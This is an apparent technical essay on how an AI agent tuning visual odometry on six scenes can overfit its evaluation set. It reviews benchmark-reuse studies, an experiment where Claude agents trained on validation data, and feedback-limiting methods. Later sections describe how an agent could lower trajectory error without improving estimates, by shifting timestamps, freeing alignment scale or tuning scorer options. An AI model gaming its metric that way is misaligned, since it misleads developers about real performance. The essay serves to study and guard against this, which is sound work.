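For 50 yes-or-no answers and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is 38.3. With 5,000 independent examples, the bound is 0.062, or about 6 percentage points. With six scenes, it is 1.79, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the whole range of possible scores. Asking fewer questions wouldn't make the six-scene bound small enough to be useful, since it is 0.55 even for a single version chosen in advance.

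Numerical scores reveal more than yes-or-no answers. A mean error between 0 and 50 cm, reported to the nearest millimetre, has about 500 possible values. For 5,000 examples, the bound is 18 percentage points after fifty such scores, compared with 6 after fifty yes-or-no answers. The scorer in the six-scene example also reports an error for each scene, so each round reveals even more.

The frames of one recording aren't independent draws. They share a place, drift carries over from one frame to the next, and the alignment step fits one rotation and shift to the whole path. If the developer counted each frame as a draw, six recordings of 3,000 frames each would give $n=18{,}000$ and a misleadingly small bound of 3.3 percentage points.

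The effect on the sample size is easy to work out. If any two frames of the same scene have errors with correlation $\rho$, then $S$ scenes of $f$ frames each determine the mean only as precisely as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Sf}{1+(f-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. For $\rho=0.5$ the 18,000 frames are worth 12. Longer recordings hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $S/\rho$. Even this figure describes only how precise the mean is. It doesn't make the frames independent, so the developer can't simply put it into the bound.

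The condition on the range of scores is also hard to meet, because trajectory error has no upper limit. If a setting makes the software lose track in one scene out of a hundred and end up 20 m off, these failures add 20 cm to the true mean error, yet a set of six scenes has a 94% chance of containing none of them. A bound that relies on the average of a few scenes therefore can't rule out such failures.

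The developer can fix this by capping the error of each scene. With a cap of 50 cm, every larger error counts as 50 cm, and dividing by 50 gives a score between 0 and 1. Dwork and colleagues do the same with the unlimited values in their noise example, cutting them off at a level they rarely exceed and then rescaling. In the odometry example, the rare failure then adds at most 0.5 cm to the mean, and the bound for 5,000 scenes becomes 3.1 cm. A lower cap would tighten the bound further. But the guarantee covers only the capped error, so a version that drifts by 60 cm gets the same score as one that loses track of the camera completely. The developer should therefore count the capped scenes separately.

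### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Research benchmarks have held up much better than these worst-case results suggest. The main evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had been scoring their models on for almost a decade. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could and scored a wide range of old and recent models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

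Such a drop may mean that repeated tuning inflated the old scores, that the new images are harder, or that the new sample is unlucky. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error accounts for only about a point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared successive models. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas reuse should have made them lose more, because their designers had more earlier results to learn from. On CIFAR-10, an early neural network's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while that of the best recent one fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When the researchers used only the easiest of their candidate images, the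 ImageNet scores returned almost exactly to their original levels.

Kaggle's competitions allow a more direct check because the company splits each test set in two. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout, but the private part counts only at the end. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited gaps between the two scores in individual competitions as clear evidence of overfitting through reuse. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues later examined 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little overfitting. Any overfitting among the top submissions was typically worth less than one percentage point of accuracy. Some may still have occurred, because in the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, the top tenth of submissions had more gaps too large to be explained by chance than the teams' first submissions did.

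The exceptions are more relevant to a set of six scenes. One competition had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Another had a public test set of 90 examples. In both, the top submissions' public scores differed substantially from their private scores. Roelofs and colleagues set these competitions aside as outliers, partly because such effectively small test sets are easier to overfit and give noisier scores. Thousands of frames from six scenes are much more like the recordings from seven people than like ImageNet.

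*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes the durability of the large benchmarks partly to image classifiers making very similar predictions. Their scores rise and fall together, so there are fewer independent chances for a model to score well by luck. Correlation between an agent's candidates shrinks the gain from picking the best one in the same way. Similar models can still differ in accuracy, by up to 15 points if they agree on 85% of images. Whether models for other tasks are equally similar was an open question. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, that people who check only whether a new model clearly beats their previous best learn little about the test set.

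### The compression experiment

Bertran and colleagues tested a related explanation on AI agents. They suspected that reusing an evaluation set does little harm because successful strategies can be described in a few words, even after hundreds of tests. Agents suit this experiment better than people because a researcher can start a new agent with no memory of the previous one's work.

Instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus model did three jobs. An explorer repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and read its score on a validation set, which corresponds to the visible set. A compressor read the explorer's records and described the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A reproducer received that description and the training data, but not the validation set or the explorer's code. If the reproducer does as well as the explorer,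 the useful part of what the explorer learned from the validation set must have fit into the short description.

The eight datasets covered census incomes, synthetic gene activity, film-review sentiment, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, image generation, language modelling, and people's preferences between chatbot answers. On all eight, the explorers' scores on validation data stayed close to their scores on data they never saw. The explorers set 41 new best scores over the eight runs. With 32-token descriptions, reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, for 38 of the 41. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. With 64-token descriptions, the count was still 38.

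The descriptions were short. One for CIFAR-10 gave little more than a type of network, the widths of its layers and a learning rate. For the language model, a 16-token description was enough, but performance fell sharply at 8 tokens. Reproducers given a blank description did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions contained information that the agents would not have supplied themselves.

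The 5% tolerance is generous where accuracy is high. On CIFAR-10, a model with 89.5% accuracy would count as reproducing an explorer with 94%, despite making almost twice as many errors. The formal guarantee for the descriptions is also weak. For a 32-token description, with 100,000 possible tokens and 5,000 examples, the bound is about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, and they use length as a practical stand-in for complexity.

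In a second experiment, the explorer received only one bit after each test, indicating whether the model had beaten the previous best. On unseen data from all eight datasets, these explorers did as well as those given numerical scores, or slightly better. They were limited to 50 tests and seven improvements. The limit on improvements tightens the guarantee because it allows far fewer sequences than 50 arbitrary answers would. For the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible sequences, which gives a bound of 4.7 percentage points with 5,000 examples. A sharper version for classification gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on five datasets, and Bertran and colleagues measured gaps of 0.0 to 1.9 points.

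They then tried to make the agents overfit by letting explorers open the validation examples and labels and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to come within 5% of the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64, so a failure to reproduce is strong but imperfect evidence of overfitting.

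Not all of this applies to a handful of scenes. In the ordinary runs, every validation set had at least 5,000 examples. The deliberate-exploitation runs used as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, but those agents could also train on the images directly. No run tested an agent that saw only scores from a small validation set, as the agent with six scenes does.

The reproduction test would also miss the kind of overfitting that odometry settings allow. In machine learning, the reproducer has to train a new model, which removes any advantage that came from memorised validation examples, but some odometry software has nothing to train. The three settings that Nascivera and colleagues adjusted have 420,000 combinations, so 19 bits are enough to specify one. A fresh agent given the three values would reproduce the low error on the six scenes exactly, even if the values worked badly elsewhere. Even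 a 19-bit description is too long for six scenes, since the bound for 420,000 combinations is still 1.18. The test could still expose a program that stores six complete trajectories, because they wouldn't fit into 32 tokens.

The finding about one-bit feedback may transfer better, since it suggests that agents don't need precise scores to make progress. Bertran and colleagues think this works because the agents were mostly choosing between different strategies with large effects. Nobody has tested whether one bit would be enough for an agent making small adjustments, such as changing a corner threshold for a gain of a few millimetres.

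Limiting feedback doesn't prevent leakage from a language model's original training, when the model may have seen the validation data or results obtained with it. Bertran and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, because the explorers improved gradually and very short descriptions failed, but they can't rule it out. An agent that tunes on a public odometry benchmark might similarly have learned published settings for those recordings during its training.

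### Restricting the feedback

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to withstand their own attack. It takes advantage of the fact that a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best version so far. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) points out that this is also enough for tuning settings and for deciding when to stop a training run. For a search loop, the Ladder would work as follows:

1. Choose a margin $\eta$, and set the best reported error to infinity.
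2. Compute the mean error of each new version on the evaluation set.
3. If it is lower than the best reported error by more than $\eta$, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, and make it the new best.
4. Otherwise, repeat the old best error.

If errors lie between 0 and 1, the reported best can fall only about $1/\eta$ times, so a short record of when it fell and to what value contains everything the agent has learned from the scorer. A wider margin $\eta$ shortens this record but makes the reports coarser. The best compromise sets $\eta$ at order $n^{-1/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and after $k$ submissions the reported best is then off by at most the order of $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. This bound depends on $k$ only through a logarithm, whereas under the attack on an ordinary leaderboard the error grew with $\sqrt k$. No method can achieve a worst-case error of lower order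 than $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$.

The drawback is that the agent learns nothing about small improvements, or about how badly a failed version did. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a margin of $n^{-1/3}$ is 6% of the range for 5,000 examples but 55% for six scenes. With errors capped at 50 cm, the six-scene margin would be 27 cm.

Running several agents at once requires more evaluation examples. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the permitted error. A developer who gives each of ten agents its own Ladder, and lets them share what they learn, should therefore plan for about ten times as many examples as for one agent. Halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many.

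Because a good margin is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also offer a variant that sets it automatically. It compares the new version of the system example by example with the previous best, and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. On 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. It showed only a small bias under their attack, but they call the test a heuristic because it ignores how many attempts were made and how those attempts depended on earlier scores.

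The table compares three rules for accepting a change in the six-scene example, where one standard error is 0.49 cm. It omits the rounding and assumes the agent builds on each accepted change.

| Required drop in mean error | Useless changes accepted | Apparent gain from ten useless changes | Chance of accepting a real gain of 0.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any drop | 50% | 1.95 cm | 85% |
| More than 0.49 cm | 16% | 1.19 cm | 51% |
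| More than 1 cm | 2% | 0.24 cm | 15% |

A margin of 1 cm removes most of the false gain, but it also rejects most real improvements of 0.5 cm. With only six scenes, no margin avoids this trade-off.

The one-bit variant of Bertran and colleagues has no margin:

1. Fix the maximum number of tests and the maximum number of improvements in advance.
2. Compare each new version with the best so far.
3. Answer "improved" if its error is lower by any amount, and make it the new best. Otherwise answer "not improved".
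4. Stop when either limit is reached.

The agent then learns nothing about the size of an improvement or about individual scenes. The search also ends early if improvements come quickly, and the developer can't extend the limits afterwards without losing the guarantee. The guarantee can justify these restrictions when there are thousands of examples. With six scenes, one-bit feedback doesn't stop lucky changes from accumulating, because a loop that keeps every apparent improvement uses only the yes or no anyway. The first row of the table applies until the limit on improvements takes effect. If that limit is seven, the baseline counts as one, and six useless changes could still lower the measured error by about 2.3 cm.

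Dwork and colleagues take a different approach with Thresholdout, which protects a second set of data while the agent works freely on the first. In the odometry example, the agent would have full access to the visible set, and Thresholdout would control access to a group of held-out scenes:

1. Choose a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$ for the number of times the two sets may disagree.
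2. For each version, compute the mean score on both sets.
3. If the two means differ by less than $T$ plus some random noise, return the score on the visible set.
4. If they differ by more, return the held-out score with fresh noise added, draw new noise for the threshold, and reduce the budget by one.
5. When the budget is used up, answer no more questions.

As long as the scores agree, the agent learns only that they agree. With n held-out examples, the number of questions can therefore grow exponentially in n, provided the number of disagreements grows more slowly than n².

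In a test on artificial data, Dwork and colleagues gave 10,000 examples each to a training set and a holdout set. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They selected attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on both sets. Cross-validation would not have helped, because it would also have used the same data to choose the attributes and test the result. When they accessed the holdout set through Thresholdout, the false accuracy on that set essentially disappeared. When 20 of the attributes did carry information about the label, the same procedure still found a good classifier.

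The proof requires far more data than the experiment used. Its formulas require about 15 million independent examples for 200 questions, up to ten disagreements, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say that these values are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with much less noise than the proof requires.

With only a few scenes, even a lenient privacy guarantee would require too much noise. Thresholdout relies on differential privacy, which limits how much replacing any one example can change the probability of an answer. With six held-out scenes and a budget of one disagreement, keeping that change within a factor of 2.7 requires noise with a scale of one-third of the score's range. If the developer caps errors at 50 cm, the noise scale is about 17 cm, which is more than the baseline error on five of the six visible scenes.

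## Parameters that fit particular scenes

A setting can lower the error on the six scenes because it suits their lighting, texture, speed or layout, and still raise the error on other scenes. Three thresholds show how this happens.

### Three thresholds

FAST, a common corner detector, compares each pixel with 16 others on a small circle around it. It marks a corner where a long enough arc of the circle is brighter or darker than the centre by more than a threshold. Suppose the corner of a door frame in a well-lit office differs from the wall by 60 grey levels out of 255. In a storeroom with a quarter of the light and the same exposure, the difference is 15. FAST finds the corner in both rooms with a threshold of 12, but only in the office with a threshold of 21.

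The higher threshold works better in bright scenes with plenty of texture, because the program then follows only strong corners, which it is likely to find again in the next image. Dim scenes, plain scenes and fast motion, which blurs the image and reduces contrast, need the lower one. The camera can't fully compensate for poor light, because a longer exposure adds blur and amplifying the signal adds noise, which the program can mistake for corners when the threshold is low.

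The outlier-rejection threshold sets how large a match's error can be before the program discards it. Suppose correct matches in slow, sharp video have horizontal and vertical errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels each. A threshold of 1 pixel then keeps 86% of them. If fast motion triples the errors, the same threshold keeps only 20%, and the program may have too few points left to compute the motion. A threshold of 3 pixels would keep 86% of the blurred matches, but it would also keep more wrong ones. If wrong matches are spread evenly within 10 pixels of the correct position, the share kept rises from 1% to 9%. Repeated texture, such as tiles or shelving, produces more wrong matches.

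The best value can be far from the default. In *Look Ma, No Ground Truth!* (2024), Fontan, Civera and colleagues varied a similar threshold in GLOMAP, a program that reconstructs camera positions from a set of images. On one sequence, the best value was about a tenth of the default and reduced the error from 1.3 to 0.8 mm.

Suppose that in the visible scenes, two views of the same place have a similarity score of at least 0.62, and views of different places never score above 0.45. Any loop-closure threshold between those values gives the same error, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another. But in a hotel with identical corridors, views of two different floors might score 0.58, and a threshold of 0.5 would join them. A threshold of 0.6 would avoid this but could miss a genuine return after dark, when the place looks different. If no visible scene includes a return visit, a strict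 threshold does not worsen the score, and the agent could even switch loop closure off to save computing time.

A simple model shows how the agent arrives at a compromise that suits the majority. Near its best value $\theta_s$, the error in scene $s$ often grows roughly with the square of the distance from that value:

$$E_s(\theta)=e_s+c_s(\theta-\theta_s)^2,\qquad \theta^*=\frac{\sum_s c_s\theta_s}{\sum_s c_s}$$

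Here $e_s$ is the lowest error possible in that scene, $c_s$ is how sensitive the scene's error is to the setting, and $\theta^*$ is the value with the lowest mean error. Suppose five bright scenes work best with a corner threshold of 24 and a dim one with 6, and $c_s$ is 0.01 cm for all of them. The agent will settle on 21. Compared with a threshold of 12, this lowers the error by 1.35 cm in each bright scene and raises it by 1.89 cm in the dim one, so the mean falls by 0.81 cm.

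The model works only while the program has enough corners to track. In the storeroom, white labels and a lamp may still exceed a threshold of 21. In a darker stairwell, perhaps nothing does, and the error then jumps from centimetres to metres. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The search makes such a failure more likely because it keeps moving each setting as long as the score on the visible scenes improves, with no evidence about where the failures begin.

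### A lower mean with one worse scene

Suppose the agent adjusts all three thresholds in the six-scene example and obtains the errors in the third column below. The last column shows another version it tried.

| Scene | Before tuning | Tuned version | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Office | 6 cm | 5 cm | 5.5 cm |
| 2. Office | 7 cm | 5 cm | 6 cm |
| 3. Meeting room | 8 cm | 6 cm | 7 cm |
| 4. Corridor | 9 cm | 7 cm | 8 cm |
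| 5. Dim storeroom | 12 cm | 13 cm | 11.5 cm |
| 6. Long corridor | 18 cm | 16 cm | 14.5 cm |
| Mean | 10.00 cm | 8.67 cm | 8.75 cm |

The agent keeps the tuned version because it has the lowest mean error, although the storeroom got worse. The mean depends only on the total error, and the other five scenes improved by a combined 9 cm while the storeroom worsened by 1 cm. The agent would have accepted the tuned version even if the storeroom error had risen to 20 cm, since the mean would still have been 9.8 cm. The alternative improves every scene, but its mean is 0.08 cm higher than the tuned version's.

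If new places resemble the six scenes in equal proportions, the tuned version is still a real improvement over the original. Places like the storeroom would have to make up about 64% of the robot's surroundings before the loss there outweighed the gains elsewhere. More seriously, the 1 cm loss may be an early sign of the failure in darker places, which none of the six scenes can reveal.

A difference in a scene's error between two single runs may also be noise. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.6 cm, that difference has a standard deviation of 0.85 cm. A rule that no scene may get worse would therefore be too strict for single runs. About half the time, it would reject a change that truly lowered every scene's error by 1 cm. Averaging five runs of each version would reduce that to less than 3%.

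*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) reports a choice like this in a real agent's search, though in a different field. The agent, Hermes running on GPT-5.5, tried to improve a formula that predicts how much land burns in each region of the world. The existing model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. A term that suppresses fire corrects those regions, but it can also wrongly reduce the prediction in boreal forest, which does burn.

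The agent produced two versions of the same idea. The more aggressive one had a global score of 0.6774 and the gentler one 0.6767, where higher is better. In the boreal regions, the aggressive version's score fell by 0.086 and the gentler one's by 0.004. An agent choosing by the global score would have kept the aggressive version. In this run, a monitoring program outside the agent passed the regional results to a separate instance of the language model, which rejected the aggressive version, and the gentler one was accepted.

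Srinivasan and Paragiri call this an inversion and describe the global difference of 0.0007 as within noise. The two versions were therefore practically tied on the aggregate score, and only the regional scores were useful for choosing between them. Srinivasan and Paragiri present one clean example and don't estimate how often inversions occur. Asking the agent to check regions itself didn't reliably prevent the problem. Their basic instructions required regional checks, but an agent given only those instructions still produced a version that worsened results in the boreal regions.

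The equivalent check for odometry is to look at each of the six errors separately before accepting a version. But the fire researchers knew in advance that boreal forest mattered. A developer whose recordings include only one dim room has little basis for judging how a version performs in dim rooms in general.

### What tuning studies measured

Engineers know this trade-off from tuning by hand. The tuning guide for Cartographer, an open-source laser SLAM system, describes a recording in which someone carries the scanner over a ramp in a museum. The software assumed a flat floor, and its position estimate slipped. The developers fixed this by setting a weight to 200, which made the program rely less on matching laser scans and more on its other sensors. The same weight caused slipping in another recording, so they lowered it to 100, which was worse for the ramp but avoided slipping in both.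 They advise tuning "for a platform, not a particular bag", where a bag is a recording.

*Parameter Sensitivity Analysis for Aerial LiDAR-Inertial Odometries in low-altitude flights* measured such effects for Cartographer and another laser-based system, FAST-LIO2, on 60 combinations of drone flight and laser scanner. The tests covered 1,458 configurations of Cartographer and 972 of FAST-LIO2 for each combination. In one of the two datasets, choosing the best configuration for each recording cut the ATE by an average of 14 cm, or 54%, compared with the default values.

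For Cartographer, the best way to adjust the most influential setting depended on the environment. This setting is the maximum range, beyond which the program ignores laser measurements, and the researchers tried 20, 35 and 50 m. With a 16-beam scanner, a longer range went with higher error on four flights in small enclosures (correlations from 0.50 to 0.80) and with lower error on three flights through larger, mixed surroundings (correlations from −0.47 to −0.54).

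Even two flights over the same empty plaza, both with another 16-beam scanner, gave opposite correlations of 0.72 and −0.28. The second flight was about half as fast, and 31% of its laser measurements were shorter than 5 m, compared with 12% for the first. The scanner also mattered. With a 128-beam model that had a much taller field of view, a longer range went with a lower error on 15 of 16 flights.

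Some settings had more consistent effects. For FAST-LIO2, a longer range helped in 36 of the 38 cases where the setting had a strong influence, and a finer map helped in 47 of 50. Values for these settings are more likely to carry over to new scenes than values for settings whose effect changes direction.

The researchers turned these findings into recommended values, which gave errors within 5 cm of the best configuration's in 94% of cases. That figure is weak evidence about new places, because the recommendations came from the same flights and the researchers used each recording's ground truth to choose the two most important settings separately for that recording. They held back 20% of their data to test a statistical model that predicts error from the settings, but they split the data by configuration, not by scene. The 5 cm margin is also generous when errors are small. On one flight,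 the recommendations counted as a success with an error of 4.7 cm, although the best configuration gave 2.4 cm. The researchers switched off loop closure, so the experiments provide no evidence about its threshold.

In *Hyperparameter Optimization for SLAM*, a University of Alberta master's thesis, Montemayor Castillo (2022) directly tested whether tuned settings transfer. He tuned ORB-SLAM2, a camera-based system, on street recordings from the KITTI driving benchmark. Of the parameters examined, the initial threshold for corner detection had the strongest correlation with error. Four automatic search methods then adjusted five of the parameters, including this threshold, on a 21-second clip from a single drive.

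The search found 533 configurations that beat the default on that clip. Montemayor Castillo ran each of them once on ten other recordings, eight of them shortened, chose nine of the best, and then ran each of those 50 times on all ten recordings at full length. The tuning clip was separate from the test recordings, but the test recordings were also used to select the nine configurations.

Despite this advantage, none of the nine beat the default everywhere, and all nine were worse on sequence 03. They also split into two groups on two other sequences:

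| Configurations | Error on sequence 01 | Error on sequence 09 |
|---|---|---|
| Five from grid search | Down 49–51% | Up 162–198% |
| Four from other methods | Unchanged or down 1% | Down 28–60% |

The thesis ranks configurations by the number of recordings on which they did no worse than the default. One grid-search configuration was among the best by that count, with eight out of ten, although it nearly tripled the error on sequence 09. If differences within the default's confidence interval are treated as zero, its mean error over the ten recordings was about 7% higher than the default's. Another configuration did no worse on only seven recordings, but its mean error was about 7% lower than the default's. Counting recordings can therefore hide a large increase in error, just as averaging can hide which recordings got worse.

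Luck also played a part in the selection. The first round compared one run of each configuration with a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 100 default runs, which is much narrower than the spread of single runs. If errors are normally distributed, a single run of a configuration no better than the default would fall below the interval about 42% of the time. Among 533 such configurations, nine or ten would then beat the default on at least eight of ten recordings by chance. The thesis lists 15 that reached this threshold. Montemayor Castillo suspects that the settings overfitted the tuning clip but also mentions tracking failures and differences between environments as possible causes.

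The drone and driving studies show that settings can be specific to scenes, but no AI agent did the tuning in them. They therefore don't show how much of an agent's typical gain would disappear in new places, especially when the agent can also rewrite the code. There is no known controlled experiment in which an agent tunes odometry on one set of scenes and researchers then re-score the result on unseen scenes. Li and colleagues scored their agent-built SLAM module on all fourteen recordings of one drone dataset, while Askarbekuly and colleagues used held-out data but worked on text.

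### Tuning without ground truth

One way to make settings less specific is to tune on many more kinds of scene. Video is cheap to record, but ground truth often requires tracking cameras or other expensive equipment. Fontan and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only the images:

1. Run the system $k$ times on the original images.
2. Run it $k_\Delta$ times on copies with random noise added to the pixels.
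3. Compute the ATE between each original trajectory $t_i$ and each noisy one $t_{\Delta,j}$, as if one of them were the ground truth.
4. Average the results and choose the setting with the lowest average.

$$\text{ATE without ground truth}=\frac{1}{k\,k_\Delta}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k_\Delta}\mathrm{ATE}(t_i,t_{\Delta,j})$$

A single unknown $x$ with a measurement $z=ax+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$, illustrates the reasoning. The estimate $z/a$ has error variance $\sigma^2/a^2$. Adding noise of variance $\Delta\sigma^2$ to the measurement moves the estimate by an amount with variance $\Delta\sigma^2/a^2$. With a larger $a$, the estimate therefore has a smaller error and moves less when noise is added. A developer can observe this movement without knowing $x$. The argument assumes that the full system responds roughly linearly to noise, which Fontan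 and colleagues checked for GLOMAP.

They then adjusted one setting at a time. For GLOMAP, the method reduced the true error in 14 of 15 tests. In the other test, the value it chose raised the error by 18.5%, although another value would have lowered it by 9%. The average reduction over all 15 was 26%, compared with 32% when they tuned with ground truth. For DROID-SLAM, which uses neural networks, the method reduced the error in all nine tests, by an average of 6%, compared with 11% when they tuned with ground truth.

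These tests tuned each setting on the same sequence that supplied the final score. They show that tuning can work without ground truth, but not that the chosen values carry over to other sequences. The six-scene developer could benefit by adding hundreds of ordinary videos to the visible set.

The method also takes a lot of computing time. Its match with true error improved as the number of noisy runs rose from 6 to 60. To compare 200 versions on 60 recordings, with 60 noisy runs of each recording per version, an agent would need 720,000 runs. At one minute per run, that would take 500 days on one computer.

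A more basic limitation is that the measure reflects only how much the trajectory changes when the images change. It doesn't reveal an error that is the same in every run, such as a false loop closure that always joins the same two corridors. A program that ignored the images and always returned the same path would score a perfect zero. An agent told to minimise this number would need another check on its work.

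### Changing settings while the camera runs

The other approach is to change the parameters as the scene changes. The controller that Nascivera and colleagues built receives a compressed version of the current image, the recent numbers of tracked points and the current values of its three settings, and uses them to choose new values. In principle, it can lower the corner threshold when the robot enters the storeroom and raise it again in the office.

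The controller learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The reward depended on accurate tracking, points spread well across the image and low computing time, but not on trajectory error. Training used 68,000 computer-generated frames, with artificial blur and noise that switched on and off within each sequence. The controller then ran on three real datasets without further tuning.

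The 3.8% to 8.7% reductions in error were relative to one fixed configuration optimised on the same artificial data. Nascivera and colleagues also tested the default settings that the odometry software provides for each dataset or sequence, and these had the lowest mean error on all three:

| Dataset | Fixed, tuned on artificial data | Changed online | Fixed, tuned for the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
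| EuRoC | 15.3 cm | 14.7 cm | 13.9 cm |
| TUM-VI | 8.9 cm | 8.4 cm | 7.5 cm |
| UZH-FPV | 35.5 cm | 32.4 cm | 31.5 cm |

The controller closed between a third and nearly four-fifths of the gap between the two fixed configurations. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap matters, because the dataset-specific settings may suit the cameras and surroundings in general or may partly fit the recordings used for scoring.

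Mean error also doesn't reflect an advantage of the controller on UZH-FPV, a drone-racing dataset with fast flight. Over ten runs, 280 frames had fewer than eight tracked points with the dataset-specific settings, compared with none with the controller. For fewer than 20 points, the counts were 4,990 and 400. A badly chosen threshold makes odometry lose track by leaving it too few points, so a developer might reasonably accept a slightly higher mean error to have fewer of these frames.

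In tests on artificial video at 40 frames per second with a tight limit on computing time, the controller's online adjustments reduced the median tracking error but raised the mean by 33%, because the worst errors became larger. The controller was also trained on particular scenes, and an agent that tuned the controller's reward or network on six recordings could fit it to those recordings too.

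## Lower trajectory error from changes in how it is computed

An agent can lower ATE without changing any estimated position. The score also depends on the positions' timestamps, how the scorer aligns the estimated and reference paths, which positions it includes, and how it averages the distances between them. In lecture slides, Scaramuzza, a robotics researcher in Zurich, describes ATE as a single number with many parameters to specify. Freezing the scorer fixes only some of these parameters, because the agent's program still determines which positions are output and what timestamps they have.

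### Matching timestamps

The standard scripts from the Technical University of Munich pair estimated and true positions whose timestamps differ by at most 0.02 seconds, unless the user sets another limit (TUM Computer Vision Group, *Useful tools for the RGB-D benchmark*).

A camera moving at 2 m/s covers 4 cm in 20 ms. If the program stamps every position 20 ms late, the scorer compares each one with a true position 4 cm further along. On a straight path at constant speed, alignment removes this error by shifting the whole path 4 cm. But on a trip down a corridor and back, the error reverses direction on the return, so no single shift can remove it. Suppose the software's own error is 3 cm and unrelated to the direction of travel. ATE is then $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ cm. Correcting the timestamps lowers it to 3 cm, a 40% reduction, without changing any estimated position.

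A program can easily produce late stamps by accident if it stamps each position when it publishes the result instead of when the sensor took the measurement. The delay then includes the computing time, so any change that only makes the code faster will lower ATE without making the estimates more accurate. The shorter delay does help a robot that treats each published position as current.

The matching rule can add error. Zhang and Scaramuzza (2019), in *Rethinking Trajectory Evaluation for SLAM*, point out that most tools match each estimate to the nearest true position in time, which is acceptable only if the ground truth has a high enough rate. With 20 true positions per second, a 20 ms limit on the time difference discards about a fifth of the estimates and leaves the rest with a typical timing mismatch of 11.5 ms, or 2.3 cm at 2 m/s. A true error of 3 cm would then appear as 3.8 cm. Interpolating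 between neighbouring true positions would remove most of the difference, so switching to interpolation can lower the reported error without improving the system.

The two paths must also describe the same point on the device. NTU VIRAL's *Evaluation Tutorial* explains this for a dataset of drone flights. A laser tracker follows a prism mounted about 0.4 m from the centre of the drone's body, while the software estimates the position of the centre. If the drone faces one way for half the flight and the opposite way for the other half, the horizontal part of the offset, about 0.29 m, reverses, so alignment can't remove it. The dataset's script therefore converts each estimate to the prism's position before comparing the paths. If a scorer lacked this step, an agent could remove a large error just by reporting the position of a different point on the drone.

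### Aligning the paths

Alignment with a free scale factor can never give a higher error than alignment with the scale fixed at 1, and the difference has a simple formula. Let $r$ be the root-mean-square distance of the estimated positions from their centroid, and $s^*$ the best scale factor. The best rotation is the same for any positive scale. With that rotation and the best shift, the mean squared distance is a quadratic function of the scale, with its minimum at $s^*$ and a leading coefficient of $r^2$. Therefore

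$$\mathrm{ATE}_{\text{fixed}}^2=\mathrm{ATE}_{\text{free}}^2+(1-s^*)^2r^2$$

Suppose a robot circles a room with $r=3$ m and its software overstates distances by about 2%, so that $s^*=0.98$. The second term is then the square of 6 cm. If all other errors amount to 5 cm, ATE is 7.8 cm with a fixed scale and 5 cm with a free one. Freeing the scale lowers the score by 36%, but the software still overstates the length of a 10 m corridor by about 20 cm.

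*The TUM VI Benchmark for Evaluating Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2018) allows only a rotation and a shift when aligning the estimated path with the true one, because the systems it tests combine cameras with motion sensors and can measure real distances. Lee and Civera give an extreme example of the error that a free scale can hide. Someone attaches a camera to one end of a rod and the tracking markers to the other, then swings the camera in a circle around the markers. If the scorer treats the markers' position as the camera's, the path it compares against is a single point. A scale factor of zero shrinks any estimated path to that point, so ATE is zero whatever the software produced.

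The error also depends on which positions are used for alignment. Some evaluations, such as the one in *Real-time Event-camera Stereo Visual Odometry via Keytime Gaussian Process Regression* (2026), match only the first pose. If the software's initial heading is off by 1° and it then tracks a 10 m corridor without further error, the estimated path ends 17 cm to one side, and the root-mean-square error is about 10 cm. Aligning over the whole path reduces the error to zero.

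Zhang and Scaramuzza object to best-fit alignment in principle, because the scorer computes the alignment from the same estimate it then evaluates. Their alternative takes every possible alignment into account instead of choosing the best one. A more immediate problem for a search loop is that an agent that can set the scorer's options can tune them like any other parameter. The Munich scripts accept a scale factor and a time offset from the user, and the TUM Computer Vision Group's *Submission form for automatic evaluation of RGB-D SLAM results* has a field for each.

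### Choosing which positions count

Suppose 90% of the frames in a recording have an error of 5 cm and the other 10%, from a blurred stretch, have an error of 30 cm. Leaving aside small changes in alignment, ATE is

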